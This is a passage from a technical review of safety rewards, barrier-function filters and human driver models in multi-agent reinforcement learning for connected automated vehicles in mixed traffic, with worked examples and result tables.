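SCIC, Causality Aware and MAACKTR are all multi-agent learning methods. In medium traffic, SCIC had the lowest minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of the eight methods but crashed far less often than MAACKTR. In dense traffic, three methods had almost the same minimum TTC, but their crash rates ranged from 10.7% to 39.3%.

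An episode's minimum time-to-collision depends on a single moment. If an episode with a crash counts as zero, MAACKTR's crash-free episodes had an average minimum of about 1.7 seconds and SCIC's about 0.6. SCIC's vehicles would then have routinely come very close, usually without crashing, while MAACKTR's kept more distance except when they crashed. The average over all episodes hides this difference.

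The share of time steps below the TTC threshold matches the crash rate better than minimum TTC does. In medium and dense traffic it ranks the eight methods in almost the same order as the crash rate, with only plain MAPPO and Chen and colleagues' method swapping places. It fails in light traffic, though, where Causality Aware looked safer than Chen and colleagues' method on both TTC measures but crashed almost seven times as often. Minimum TTC alone is therefore a poor basis for calling one policy safer than another. It is unnecessary at these crash rates, because 300 episodes contain enough crashes to count. Researchers would need it most for policies that rarely crash, but those are much harder to compare.

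### Blocking an action at the last moment

A cost limit shapes the policy in training, whereas a safety filter checks each action during driving, before the vehicle carries it out. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, from August 2026, compares such a check with penalties. In its scenario, a CAV drives in a lane where half of the vehicles are HDVs and has to move to the back of a platoon in the next lane, which only CAVs may use. Every half second, the CAV either changes lane or picks one of five accelerations.

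The reward gives 100 for joining and subtracts 50 for joining in the wrong place or not at all, and 10,000 for a collision. It also subtracts 100 for a join at a TTC below 2 seconds and 50 for staying in lane at a TTC below 1 second. A risky join therefore earns zero, which is still better than failing. Ignoring the smaller terms and discounting, a CAV that must choose between a risky join and a failure should take the risk if

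$$-10{,}000\,p > -50, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 0.5\%$$

where $p$ is the probability of a crash. Without the TTC penalty the limit would be about 1.5%.

The researchers trained three standard algorithms on this reward. PPO, which updates the policy directly in small steps, joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in less than 1% at every traffic level. DQN and DDQN, which estimate the value of each action and pick the best one, succeeded less than 90% of the time when the platoon lane was busiest, mostly because they failed to join. Training without the TTC penalty removed many of these failures but generally raised the collision rates.

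The researchers then tried replacing the TTC penalty with a check that uses the same thresholds. The check blocks any lane change that would start at a TTC below 2 seconds and any speed change that would start at a TTC below 1 second. The table covers the four settings with the busiest platoon lane.

| Algorithm with the check | Success | Collision | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6% to 93.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% to 8.3% |
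| DDQN | 95.5% to 97.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% to 4.3% |
| PPO | 94.4% to 96.9% | 0.0% to 0.1% | 2.8% to 5.2% |

With DQN and DDQN, the check led to more successful joins and fewer collisions than the penalty. With PPO, it removed nearly all the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful joins. The check makes CAVs abandon some attempts, many of which would have succeeded at a TTC below 2 seconds. This seems worthwhile, since a CAV that gives up can stay in its lane, and a collision rate approaching 1% per join would be intolerable on a real motorway. The check does not prevent every collision (PPO's rate was still 0.1%), because TTC assumes constant speeds and half a second passes before the next decision.

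### Zero collisions, but why?

When a system has both penalties and a check, a good safety record doesn't show which of them produced it. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, trained CAVs to change lanes so that they end up behind one another and can form platoons. They simulated a three-lane road with 24 vehicles, of which 12.5%, 37.5% or 50% were CAVs in the tests. The team reward subtracts 5 for each collision. It also subtracts a TTC penalty, averaged over the CAVs, of up to 1 point when the TTC to the vehicle ahead is below 1 second and up to half a point when it is between 1 and 2 seconds.

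Two checks screen the policy's lane changes before the vehicle carries them out. One allows a lane change only if the TTC to the vehicles in the target lane is above 2.5 seconds. The other stops two CAVs from moving into the same gap at the same decision step. None of the three learned policies had a collision at any penetration rate, and their average minimum TTC to the vehicle ahead in the same lane stayed above 4 seconds.

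The reward's safety terms probably had little to do with this in the tests. No recorded TTC fell below 2 seconds, so the TTC penalty never applied, and there were no collisions to trigger the collision penalty. The safety terms may have helped during training, but the study doesn't show whether they did. Mu and colleagues retrained the policy with different weights for speed, platooning and lane changes. Across these versions, the number of lane changes per CAV ranged from 1.0 to 3.0, while the share of CAVs in platoons barely changed. The researchers kept the safety terms fixed on the grounds that a policy without them would be unsafe. A useful test would have been to drop the safety terms and keep the checks, and then the reverse.

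The zero collision rate is also limited evidence of safety because each setting had only 100 test episodes. A policy that crashes in 2% of episodes has a 13% chance of completing 100 without a crash. A common rule-based lane-change model without these two checks had collisions in up to 2% of episodes, a difference of about two crashes.

### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

A yes-or-no check is too coarse for controlling acceleration, because the safe action may be to accelerate a little less. *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Yan and Yang, 2024) presents an early version of a finer tool for mixed traffic. Five vehicles drive in one lane, and the third is the only CAV. The learned policy proposes an acceleration, and a safety layer uses a control barrier function to find and add the smallest correction that keeps a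 safety margin from shrinking too fast. If the policy proposes 1 m/s² and the margin allows at most −2 m/s², the layer adds −3 m/s².

Zhou and colleagues had already given the policy a logarithmic TTC penalty with a threshold of 4 seconds. They argue that such a penalty cannot guarantee safety, since nobody can verify what a neural network will do in every situation. In their tests, the CAV without the layer hit the car in front when that car braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. A simple car-following formula with no learning avoided the crash. The policy's training had included only random changes in the lead vehicle's speed, not braking like this. With the layer, the CAV did not collide, and the range of braking strengths and durations it could handle without crashing grew by almost 60%.

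The layer also works during training. The update takes the correction into account, so the policy learns from the action the car actually performs. Training converged faster with the layer than without it.

Protecting the drivers behind is harder, because a CAV cannot always keep its distance from the car ahead and also make room for a driver closing in from behind. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the margin to the car ahead a firm requirement and let the layer violate the margins of the following HDVs, subject to a penalty. When the driver directly behind the CAV sped up by mistake, the layer prevented a collision. When the last driver in the line did so, only a version that estimated each human's driving style from observation prevented one.

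The firm requirement is a headway of at least 0.3 seconds, which is 4.5 m at 15 m/s and a third of the headway below which Germany fines drivers. The calculation also assumes that the car carries out every commanded acceleration immediately. Real brakes respond with a delay, and a headway that short leaves very little time for it.

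## Rewards based on whether a vehicle can still stop

A car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 m from a stopped vehicle. Its TTC is 1.3 seconds, and if it brakes at 6 m/s² it stops after $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ m, just over a metre short of the vehicle. Another car travels at 30 m/s and is 60 m from a stopped vehicle. Its TTC is higher, at 2 seconds, but it needs 75 m to stop at the same braking rate. Even if it brakes immediately, it hits the vehicle at about 13 m/s.

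A TTC penalty can be larger for the car that can stop than for the car that cannot. With the clipped linear shape and a threshold of 4 seconds, the car that can stop loses 0.67 per step and the other loses 0.5. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the faster car, which cannot stop, receives no penalty at all. This happens because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at $a$ can stop short of a stationary obstacle only if its TTC is at least $v/(2a)$, which is 1.25 seconds at 15 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, so no single threshold suits both speeds.

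One remedy is to include braking distance directly in the reward, as *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) does with a defensive-driving term. Control barrier functions are more general because they also cover crossing paths and road edges.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

A control barrier function (CBF) starts from a margin $h$ that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a minimum clearance. In the version for computers that act in time steps, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out, the margin must satisfy

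$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_k, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

at every step $k$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a margin of 20 m may fall to 16 m in one step and to 12.8 m in the next. However long this continues, the margin never drops below zero. The name applies only if some available action satisfies the condition in every safe state.

For a car with limited brakes, the gap to the vehicle ahead fails this requirement. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains that the condition looks only at the next step and lets the margin shrink by the same fraction at any speed. At 15 m/s, a car covers 1.5 m in a step of 0.1 seconds. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the condition permits that loss until the margin falls to 7.5 m. Full braking from there still ends in an impact at almost 12 m/s.

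A smaller $\lambda$ would help in this simple case. To keep the required braking within 6 m/s² at 15 m/s, $\lambda$ has to be 0.04 or less, and the car then starts to brake at least 37.5 m from the obstacle, twice the distance it needs to stop at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, the same braking limit would require it to start at least 150 m away. A vehicle that kept such distances could hardly enter a busy roundabout.

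### Looking ahead to a standstill

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee therefore apply the condition to a different margin. For each possible action, they predict what happens if the vehicle takes it for one step and then brakes as hard as it can until it stands still, steering along the middle of its lane. They assume that every other vehicle does the same. The smallest margin along this prediction is called the backup value $B$, and the condition becomes

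$$B_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,B_k$$

For a car heading straight for a stopped vehicle, $B$ is roughly the gap minus the stopping distance. For the two cars at the start of this section, $B$ is +1.25 m for the slower one and −15 m for the faster one, so the slower car correctly gets the higher value.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a car at 15 m/s may now hold its speed until $B$ falls to 7.5 m, which happens 26 m from the obstacle. The one-step condition let it hold its speed until it was 7.5 m from the obstacle. Full braking leaves $B$ unchanged because $B$ already assumes it, so if the car could stop a moment ago, the condition never requires more than the brakes can deliver.

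However, the reward depends on what is assumed about the other vehicles. In the discussion of tailgating, two cars were both travelling at 30 m/s with 5 m between them. If both brake fully at the same moment, both stop after 75 m and are still 5 m apart, so $B$ is almost 5 m and the reward based on it is zero. But as calculated there, a follower that starts braking half a second late hits the leader. Two CAVs with a fast radio link might manage to brake together, but a human driver cannot brake at the same moment as the car ahead.

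### From a violation to a penalty

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, a paper from May, turn the one-step condition into a reward. They take the actions that the policy proposes for all vehicles and compute how far the next margin would lie above the required value. If this amount is $\psi$, the penalty is

$$r = -\min\left(\max\left(-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

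An action that satisfies the condition receives no penalty. A larger violation receives a larger penalty, up to 1 point once the violation reaches the threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$. The November paper applies the same form of penalty to the look-ahead margin. It divides a violation between two vehicles by 2.8 m, the most that their gap can shrink in one step at the speed limit of 50 km/h.

Suppose a CAV at 12 m/s is 14 m from a stopped vehicle. It needs 12 m to stop, so $B$ is 2 m, and with $\lambda = 0.2$, $B$ may fall by at most 0.4 m in one step. Holding speed would reduce $B$ by 1.2 m, exceeding the limit by 0.8 m and giving a penalty of about 0.29. Full braking incurs no penalty. A clipped TTC penalty with a threshold of 4 seconds is 0.71 at this moment for either action. It even rises when full braking begins, because the gap at first shrinks by a larger percentage than the speed. Under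 the TTC reward, the algorithm can learn that braking was right only from later steps, while the barrier penalty distinguishes the two actions immediately.

### A model-scale intersection

In May, Xu and Alrifaee compared their reward with two common ones at a simulated four-way intersection where all vehicles were CAVs. All three rewards had the same progress term and differed only in the safety part. One baseline penalised TTC below a threshold and the other penalised small distances between vehicles. Both also penalised closeness to the road edge.

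The researchers trained policies with many threshold settings for each reward, then scored them on a separate measure. Over one minute, a policy gained 1 point for every vehicle that reached its exit. It lost 1 point for every collision and a small amount for harsh acceleration and jerk.

| Safety reward | Settings tried | Average score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
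| Barrier | 9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| TTC | 20 | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | 24 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier reward's large lead in the averages depends on which settings the researchers included, and a designer would keep only the best policy. With each reward at its best setting, the barrier reward leads TTC by 0.8 points, or less than one extra arrival per minute. TTC did best with the longest time threshold tested, 6 seconds, and the smallest road-edge threshold tested, so a wider search might have closed the gap, though the barrier reward also did best at the end of its range. The stronger result is the barrier reward's low sensitivity to its settings, which all gave positive scores. This is useful when designers find their rewards by trial and error.

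The score doesn't show which policy was safer, because ten arrivals with two collisions count the same as eight arrivals with none. Xu and Alrifaee also measured how much a barrier-based filter would have had to correct each policy's actions. The correction was 1.3% for the best barrier policy, 1.9% for TTC and 10.0% for distance. This measure favours the barrier reward, because that reward trained its policy to satisfy the condition the filter enforces.

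The vehicles were also small, with a 16 cm wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s. They could brake at 5 m/s², so they could stop from top speed in 10 cm and two time steps, whereas a full-size car at 15 m/s needs 25 steps. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether a reward accounts for stopping distance, which may be why the one-step condition was good enough.

### Thirty policies on two real road layouts

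The November study used full-size cars with a speed limit of 50 km/h and braking of up to 6 m/s². All the vehicles were again CAVs. The two road layouts, a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection without traffic lights with 12 vehicles, copy real ones in Aachen, Germany. Xu and colleagues trained five policies on each layout for each of three safety rewards. All thirty policies had the same rewards for progress and arrival and the same penalties for collisions and deadlocks. The researchers then ran every policy, without a filter, on its training layout and the other one.

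| Safety reward | Collisions per km, own layout | Arrivals per second | Collisions per km, unseen layout | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Look-ahead barrier | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Collisions here include touching the edge of the lane, and a crash between two vehicles counts twice. At the speeds reached in training, the rates correspond to about seven collisions over roughly 140 km of own-layout tests for the look-ahead policies, and about 150 over roughly 170 km for the TTC policies. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

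The two barrier rewards give the cleanest comparison because they share the same margins and $\lambda$ and differ only in lookahead. The one-step version was barely better than TTC on the layouts it had trained on and worse on unseen ones. With full-size vehicles, the benefit therefore came from accounting for stopping distance and not from the barrier formula itself.

At the end of training, the look-ahead policies drove at 38 to 40% of the speed limit and the others at 47 to 51%. Driving a fifth more slowly prevents some collisions by itself, but hardly enough to explain a 17-fold difference. Arrivals stayed about the same, probably because a vehicle that crashed restarted from a new point and lost its trip. The study used a single TTC setting, and since the May results varied so much with the threshold, a better-tuned TTC reward might have narrowed the gap.

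Even the best result was one collision every 20 km, and the rate was twelve times as high on an unseen layout. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this as a general weakness. A barrier term in a reward only discourages violations, so they can still occur when conditions change, and its weight is hard to set. The low sensitivity in the May experiment is evidence that the weight is not hard to set, but only for one small intersection.

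### The same condition as a filter

Xu and colleagues also use the look-ahead condition as a safety filter to prevent collisions on any layout. At each step, every vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and route, then computes the acceleration and steering closest to the policy's proposal that satisfy the condition for its lane edges and all vehicles it could reach. To keep two vehicles from both using up the same free space, the filter divides the permitted loss of margin between them and gives more to the one approaching the other. A car whose centre is 10 m behind the next car's centre may use 76% of the permitted loss. If the computation finds no acceptable correction, the vehicle brakes fully, which the condition always permits.

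The researchers tested this on ten deliberately poor policies, which they trained with the TTC reward and stopped after a fifth of the usual training. They ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute per run, on both layouts.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Arrivals per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | |
| One-step condition, same margins | 0.61 | 0.91 | |
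| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | |
| Full braking whenever the look-ahead check fails | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Look-ahead condition | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters came after a step where no available action met the filter's condition, as with the car that notices the obstacle at 7.5 m. Replacing any doubtful action with full braking is just as safe as the look-ahead filter and almost as fast, but it uses full braking 20 times as often, which passengers would notice. The look-ahead filter took 12.6 of the 100 milliseconds available per step.

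The absence of collisions in simulation is limited evidence that the filter would prevent them on the road. The researchers prove that filtered vehicles cannot collide at any time step if they start from a state in which they can still stop, move exactly as the equations predict, cooperate, and receive each other's data without loss or delay. The simulator is built to meet all these conditions, so the tests confirm that the software matches the proof. Real cars do not meet them exactly. For example, the filter keeps 10 cm between vehicles, but if a message arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 10 m/s is already 1 metre from its reported position.

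### Training with the filter on

A policy may not learn to avoid mistakes if a filter corrects all of them. Xu and colleagues continued training the ten poor policies on both layouts with the filter on, and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed each action. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. In later tests without the filter, which were longer than those in the table, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, down from 0.89 before the further training, and arrivals rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. Further training with the TTC reward and no filter reduced collisions only to 0.59 per km, and caused 2.29 per km during training. Training with the look-ahead reward and no filter produced policies about as safe as training with the filter did, but with 0.96 collisions per km during training.

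This study and the one from May both come from the group that proposes the barrier reward, though both have published code, so others can repeat them. The best independent evidence comes from outside driving. Yang and colleagues at Caltech trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a barrier reward, a filter, both or neither. Their barrier reward also penalises the difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. The table gives the share of 1,000 random courses that the robot completed.

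| Used in training | Filter on in the test | No filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward | | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with the filter but without the barrier reward did worse without the filter than a policy with no safety training, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes how a policy trained with a filter learns to account for it, which is an advantage as long as the filter stays in place. The penalty on corrections is therefore essential for a CAV whose filter might fail or lose its radio link.

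The barrier reward alone did nearly as well as the combination with the filter. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the combination fell to 91.7% and the reward alone to 87.6%. These results support barrier rewards in general, but they don't show whether looking ahead helps, because the simulated robot sets its speed directly and can stop within one step. The study also didn't include a TTC reward.

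### A roundabout without its human drivers

Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered policies with human drivers, using drone recordings of the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans, containing 1,264 vehicles that drove a total of 115 km. They then replaced every human-driven vehicle with a CAV that entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the same route. Because the simulation had no human drivers who could react to the CAVs, it did not test mixed traffic.

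| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The CAVs had no collisions. About 90% of their time savings came before they joined the ring, because they accepted much smaller gaps. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a car on the ring when that car was 3.9 seconds from the merging point, compared with 1.4 seconds for the CAVs. The filter has no right-of-way rule and permits any entry after which everyone can still stop. In one case, a CAV on the ring had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s for a vehicle that should have waited.

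That works when the car on the ring is a CAV that has received the other's route. A human driver at 8.8 m/s who is 1.4 seconds from the merging point has about 12 m left. If they take a second to realise that the CAV won't wait, they need about 15 m to stop. The gaps that make the CAVs faster are the ones that would be most dangerous in mixed traffic. The researchers leave human drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and comfort to future work. Neither the reward nor the filter penalises jerk, which explains the rough ride.

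### Barriers that include human drivers

A barrier condition cannot directly limit what an HDV does. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) therefore constrains the CAVs ahead of the HDV. It extends the single-CAV platoon system that Zhou and colleagues published earlier that year. The platoon has eight vehicles in one lane, and the third and fifth are CAVs. As before, each vehicle's margin is its gap minus the distance it travels in 0.3 seconds. If an HDV's margin is shrinking, the safety layer calls for the CAVs ahead of it to speed up and make space.

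To do this, a CAV has to predict what the human driver will do next. A neural network estimates the driver's acceleration, and the researchers measure its errors on data not used in training. They then tighten the barrier condition by the error that 99% of cases stay below, a technique called conformal prediction. The 1% chance of a larger error applies at every step, so with ten steps per second, a prediction can fall outside the bound about once every ten seconds. Most of these misses would be harmless, but the guarantee is much weaker than "99% safe" suggests.

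As in the earlier study, the learned policy without the safety layer hit a braking vehicle despite its TTC penalty, while a simple car-following formula avoided the crash. This time the vehicle ahead braked at only 3 m/s² for four seconds. With the layer, the policy also avoided the crash, and it could handle nearly twice the range of braking strengths and durations.

In another test, the human driver behind the second CAV accelerated by mistake at 2.5 m/s² for 4.5 seconds. Both the car-following formula and the policy without the layer ended in a collision. With the layer, both CAVs sped up to make room and avoided the collision. The range of such mistakes that the platoon could absorb grew by nearly 70%. When each CAV acted without regard to the other, the margin fell below zero.

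The layer worsens performance in ordinary driving. In traffic where the lead vehicle sped up and slowed down in waves, the average headway of the CAVs rose from 1.98 to 2.10 seconds. The average difference between each vehicle's speed and the leader's rose from 3.17 to 3.83 m/s, the largest of the five controllers tested. Zhou and colleagues call this minimal, but the speed difference, which measures how well the platoon stays together, rose by about a fifth.

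When an HDV's margin conflicts with a CAV's own, the CAV's takes priority. The condition applies only one step ahead, so the study doesn't prove that the required braking always stays within the available 5 m/s². The simulated human drivers follow a formula, and the researchers assume that HDVs share their position and speed by radio, which most cars don't do. A platoon with a different number or order of CAVs needs a newly trained policy, and on a real motorway the order changes whenever someone changes lane.

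## Human drivers in simulation and on the road

The human drivers in Zhou and colleagues' platoon follow a formula, as do those in most of the studies so far. A reward can penalise only what happens in the simulator, so if no simulated driver ever looks at a phone, training gives the policy no incentive to leave room for distracted drivers.

### Two formulas for a human driver

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, sets a driver's acceleration from the vehicle ahead:

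$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (s^*/s)^2 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}\big), \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\ vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with speed and closing speed. The constants are the standstill gap $s_0$, the desired headway $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$ and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4.

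*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $T = 1.5$ s, $s_0 = 1$ m, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 3$ m/s². With these values, a driver at 12 m/s who is 20 m behind a car at 4 m/s has a desired gap of 47 m and immediately brakes at 4.9 m/s², about three times the 1.6 m/s² needed to avoid a crash.

For lane changes, many simulators use MOBIL, by Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2007). A driver changes lane if

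$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}} \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

The letters $c$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the driver, the new follower and the old follower, and the tilde marks accelerations after the lane change, usually computed with the IDM. The politeness $p$ is the weight given to the two followers' changes in acceleration. Suppose a driver behind a truck would gain 1.2 m/s², the new follower would lose 2.5 m/s² and the old follower would gain 0.5 m/s². With $p = 0.5$ the weighted sum is 0.2 m/s², which exceeds a typical threshold of 0.1 m/s², so the driver changes lanes. With $p = 1$ it is −0.8 m/s² and the driver stays. The safety limit, often 4 m/s², allows the change in both cases because MOBIL assumes that the new follower will brake.

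Both formulas give drivers exact knowledge of gaps and speeds and let them react instantly. The drivers never look away or misjudge an approaching car, and they treat an automated car like any other. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the pure IDM is mathematically collision-free, although simulating it in time steps can still produce crashes. They add random noise to each acceleration, which makes realistic traffic waves form but does not reproduce distraction, when a driver may not respond for several seconds.

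### Relying on other drivers' brakes

Suppose a CAV merges at 10 m/s, 20 m in front of a human driver travelling at 15 m/s. The TTC is 4 seconds, so a penalty with a 4-second threshold is zero. An IDM driver with the constants above immediately brakes at 5.1 m/s². The TTC rises from that moment, so the CAV never receives a penalty.

After looking away for 2.5 seconds, a real driver is 7.5 m behind the CAV at a TTC of 1.5 seconds. After four seconds of looking away, the cars collide. Because the simulator contains no such drivers, the policy learns that this merge incurs no penalty and that waiting loses time. A larger TTC weight has no effect because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

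Adding inattentive drivers to the simulator would help only a little. If one driver in 1,000 looks away for four seconds and the crash penalty is 50 points, the expected crash penalty for merging is 0.05 points, whereas waiting lost the CAV 5 points in the earlier merge example. A higher TTC threshold penalises the merge whatever the other driver does. With a 6-second threshold and the clipped linear shape, the CAV loses 0.33 per step at the start. A margin that assumes a delayed human reaction would have a similar effect.

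### Recorded, learned and self-taught drivers

Replaying recorded traffic puts real human behaviour into the simulator, but the recorded vehicles can't react to the CAV. This matters little when the recorded vehicle is ahead, because drivers rarely respond to the car behind them. But in a merge, if the CAV moves into a space that a recorded vehicle later occupied, that vehicle will drive straight through it.

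A learned driver model can react. SMART, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* includes, divides motion into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every vehicle, much as a language model predicts the next word. On a realism measure developed for Waymo's simulation challenge, SMART scores 0.74 in dense scenes, compared with 0.67 for the IDM and 0.80 for recorded driving. SMART learned only from recordings, so its predictions become less reliable when a CAV creates a situation that rarely occurs in them.

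Self-play can also produce varied drivers if each vehicle trains with its own reward weights, as in Sisask and colleagues' study. In the benchmark, every vehicle draws ten values at the start of an episode, including a collision weight between 0 and 3 and a TTC threshold between 0 and 10 seconds. It loses 0.1 reward at each step when its TTC is below the threshold. Fixing these values produces a particular driving style, with a threshold of 1 second for aggressive drivers, 3 seconds for normal drivers and 8 seconds for cautious drivers. The three styles' realism scores, 0.68 to 0.69, are barely above the IDM's.

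### The same planner among different drivers

In the benchmark's main test, a planner controls one car and one kind of driver controls the rest of the traffic. The first planner learned by self-play with the simple, fixed-weight reward described earlier. That reward has no TTC term, because only the surrounding traffic uses the randomised thresholds. The second is a hybrid that follows rules and uses the self-play policy only when every rule-based plan fails. The table counts the collisions that were the planner's fault in 1,000 dense scenes from Waymo recordings.

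| Surrounding drivers | Self-play planner: collisions / goals reached | Hybrid planner: collisions / goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, same reward | 0.5% / 96.9% | 0.3% / 95.3% |
| IDM | 4.0% / 80.2% | 0.8% / 76.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% / 81.5% | 2.3% / 84.0% |
| Aggressive style | 3.6% / 79.3% | 1.9% / 73.9% |
| Normal style | 5.0% / 73.7% | 2.8% / 67.1% |
| Cautious style | 5.1% / 69.6% | 3.6% / 60.1% |
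| Recorded drivers | 21.2% / 63.7% | 11.5% / 70.2% |

The self-play planner crashed at least seven times as often in any kind of unfamiliar traffic as it did among drivers trained the same way. Longer training did not steadily reduce its collisions with IDM drivers. The 21.2% collision rate in replayed traffic is somewhat too high, because real people would have braked for the planner in some of those scenes. The 4.0% rate among IDM drivers is probably too low, because they brake for the planner in some cases where real people would not.

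Cautious traffic was at least as hard for the planner as aggressive traffic. Cautious vehicles wait at intersections for a long time, and one reversed to make room for a turning car. A planner that predicts other vehicles will keep moving can hit one that stops, so training in simulation is not necessarily safer when the other drivers are cautious.

The benchmark also gives rare direct evidence on the TTC term. The researchers put the normal-style policy in control of the test car among IDM drivers and changed one input at a time. Setting its TTC threshold to zero, which removes the TTC penalty, raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.8% and the average speed by 0.74 m/s. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth did about as much harm, raising collisions to 4.9%. These rates correspond to 37, 48 and 49 crashes in 1,000 scenes, so chance could account for part of the increase. Training with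 randomised weights did little for transfer here, since 3.7% is close to the 4.0% of the planner with fixed weights.

### More CAVs, different traffic

A policy also faces different traffic as the penetration rate rises. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 14 city intersections. Some have traffic lights, and at others CAVs choose to stop or go, as in Islam and Li's system. The reward treats waiting much as theirs does and penalises collisions, but it has no TTC or jerk term. HDVs follow the IDM. The network has 7,897 vehicles, and the collision rate is the share of vehicles involved in at least one collision.

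| Penetration rate | 12 of 14 intersections without lights | 4 of 14 without lights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 3.14% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 3.39% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 2.48% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 1.06% |

Collisions generally fell as the share of CAVs rose, though not with every increase. Cutting traffic by a quarter usually reduced collisions too. At a CAV penetration rate of 80%, it lowered the collision rate in the network with 12 unsignalised intersections from 0.60% to 0.16%. Replacing left turns with straight-ahead movements lowered most collision rates but raised them in the network with ten unsignalised intersections, from 1.56% to 2.54% at a penetration rate of 20%.

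The absolute collision rates are implausible as forecasts. A rate of 0.60% means that about 47 vehicles collide in less than 17 minutes, which would not happen in a real city of this size. Fan's trends are more useful than the rates, and they describe the whole control system, since no test removed the collision term.

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* measured how road capacity changes as more cars use a policy trained on TTC, jerk, headway, speed and fuel terms. A hundred vehicles drove in one lane behind a simulated leader. Those not using the policy followed the IDM, and both types aimed for a headway of 1.5 seconds.

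| Learned vehicles | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.5% |

About 70% of the gain came from replacing the last quarter of the human drivers. The headway target in the reward had a larger effect. When all vehicles used the learned policy, capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour if 60% of them aimed for a headway of 1 second, and 1,508 if 60% aimed for 2 seconds. A cautious headway setting can therefore cancel the entire benefit of automation. The study reports fuel economy 29% better than the IDM's above 50 km/h, but the reward included fuel, and the IDM is a formula rather than a record of human driving. The study also had only one lane and no cut-ins, so its results leave out other drivers moving into large gaps, which is common.

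In *CoopDistill*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CAV penetration rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in a merge, a roundabout and an intersection, with 6 to 12 vehicles. A game-theoretic planner proposes accelerations along fixed paths, then a learned policy suggests changes to speed and path. The system simulates both options a short way into the future and uses the learned one only if the simulation shows no collision involving a CAV and no loss of progress. The team reward counts progress, arrivals, unfinished trips and collisions. The table pools the four penetration rates, with 120 cases at each.

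| Scene | Fixed-path planner: success / delay | Plain MAPPO: success / delay | CoopDistill: success / delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9% / 13.7 s | 100% / 12.9 s | 100% / 10.3 s |
| Roundabout | 71.7% / 30.0 s | 97.1% / 23.5 s | 98.8% / 21.8 s |
| Intersection | 86.9% / 11.5 s | 78.5% / 11.8 s | 89.0% / 10.6 s |

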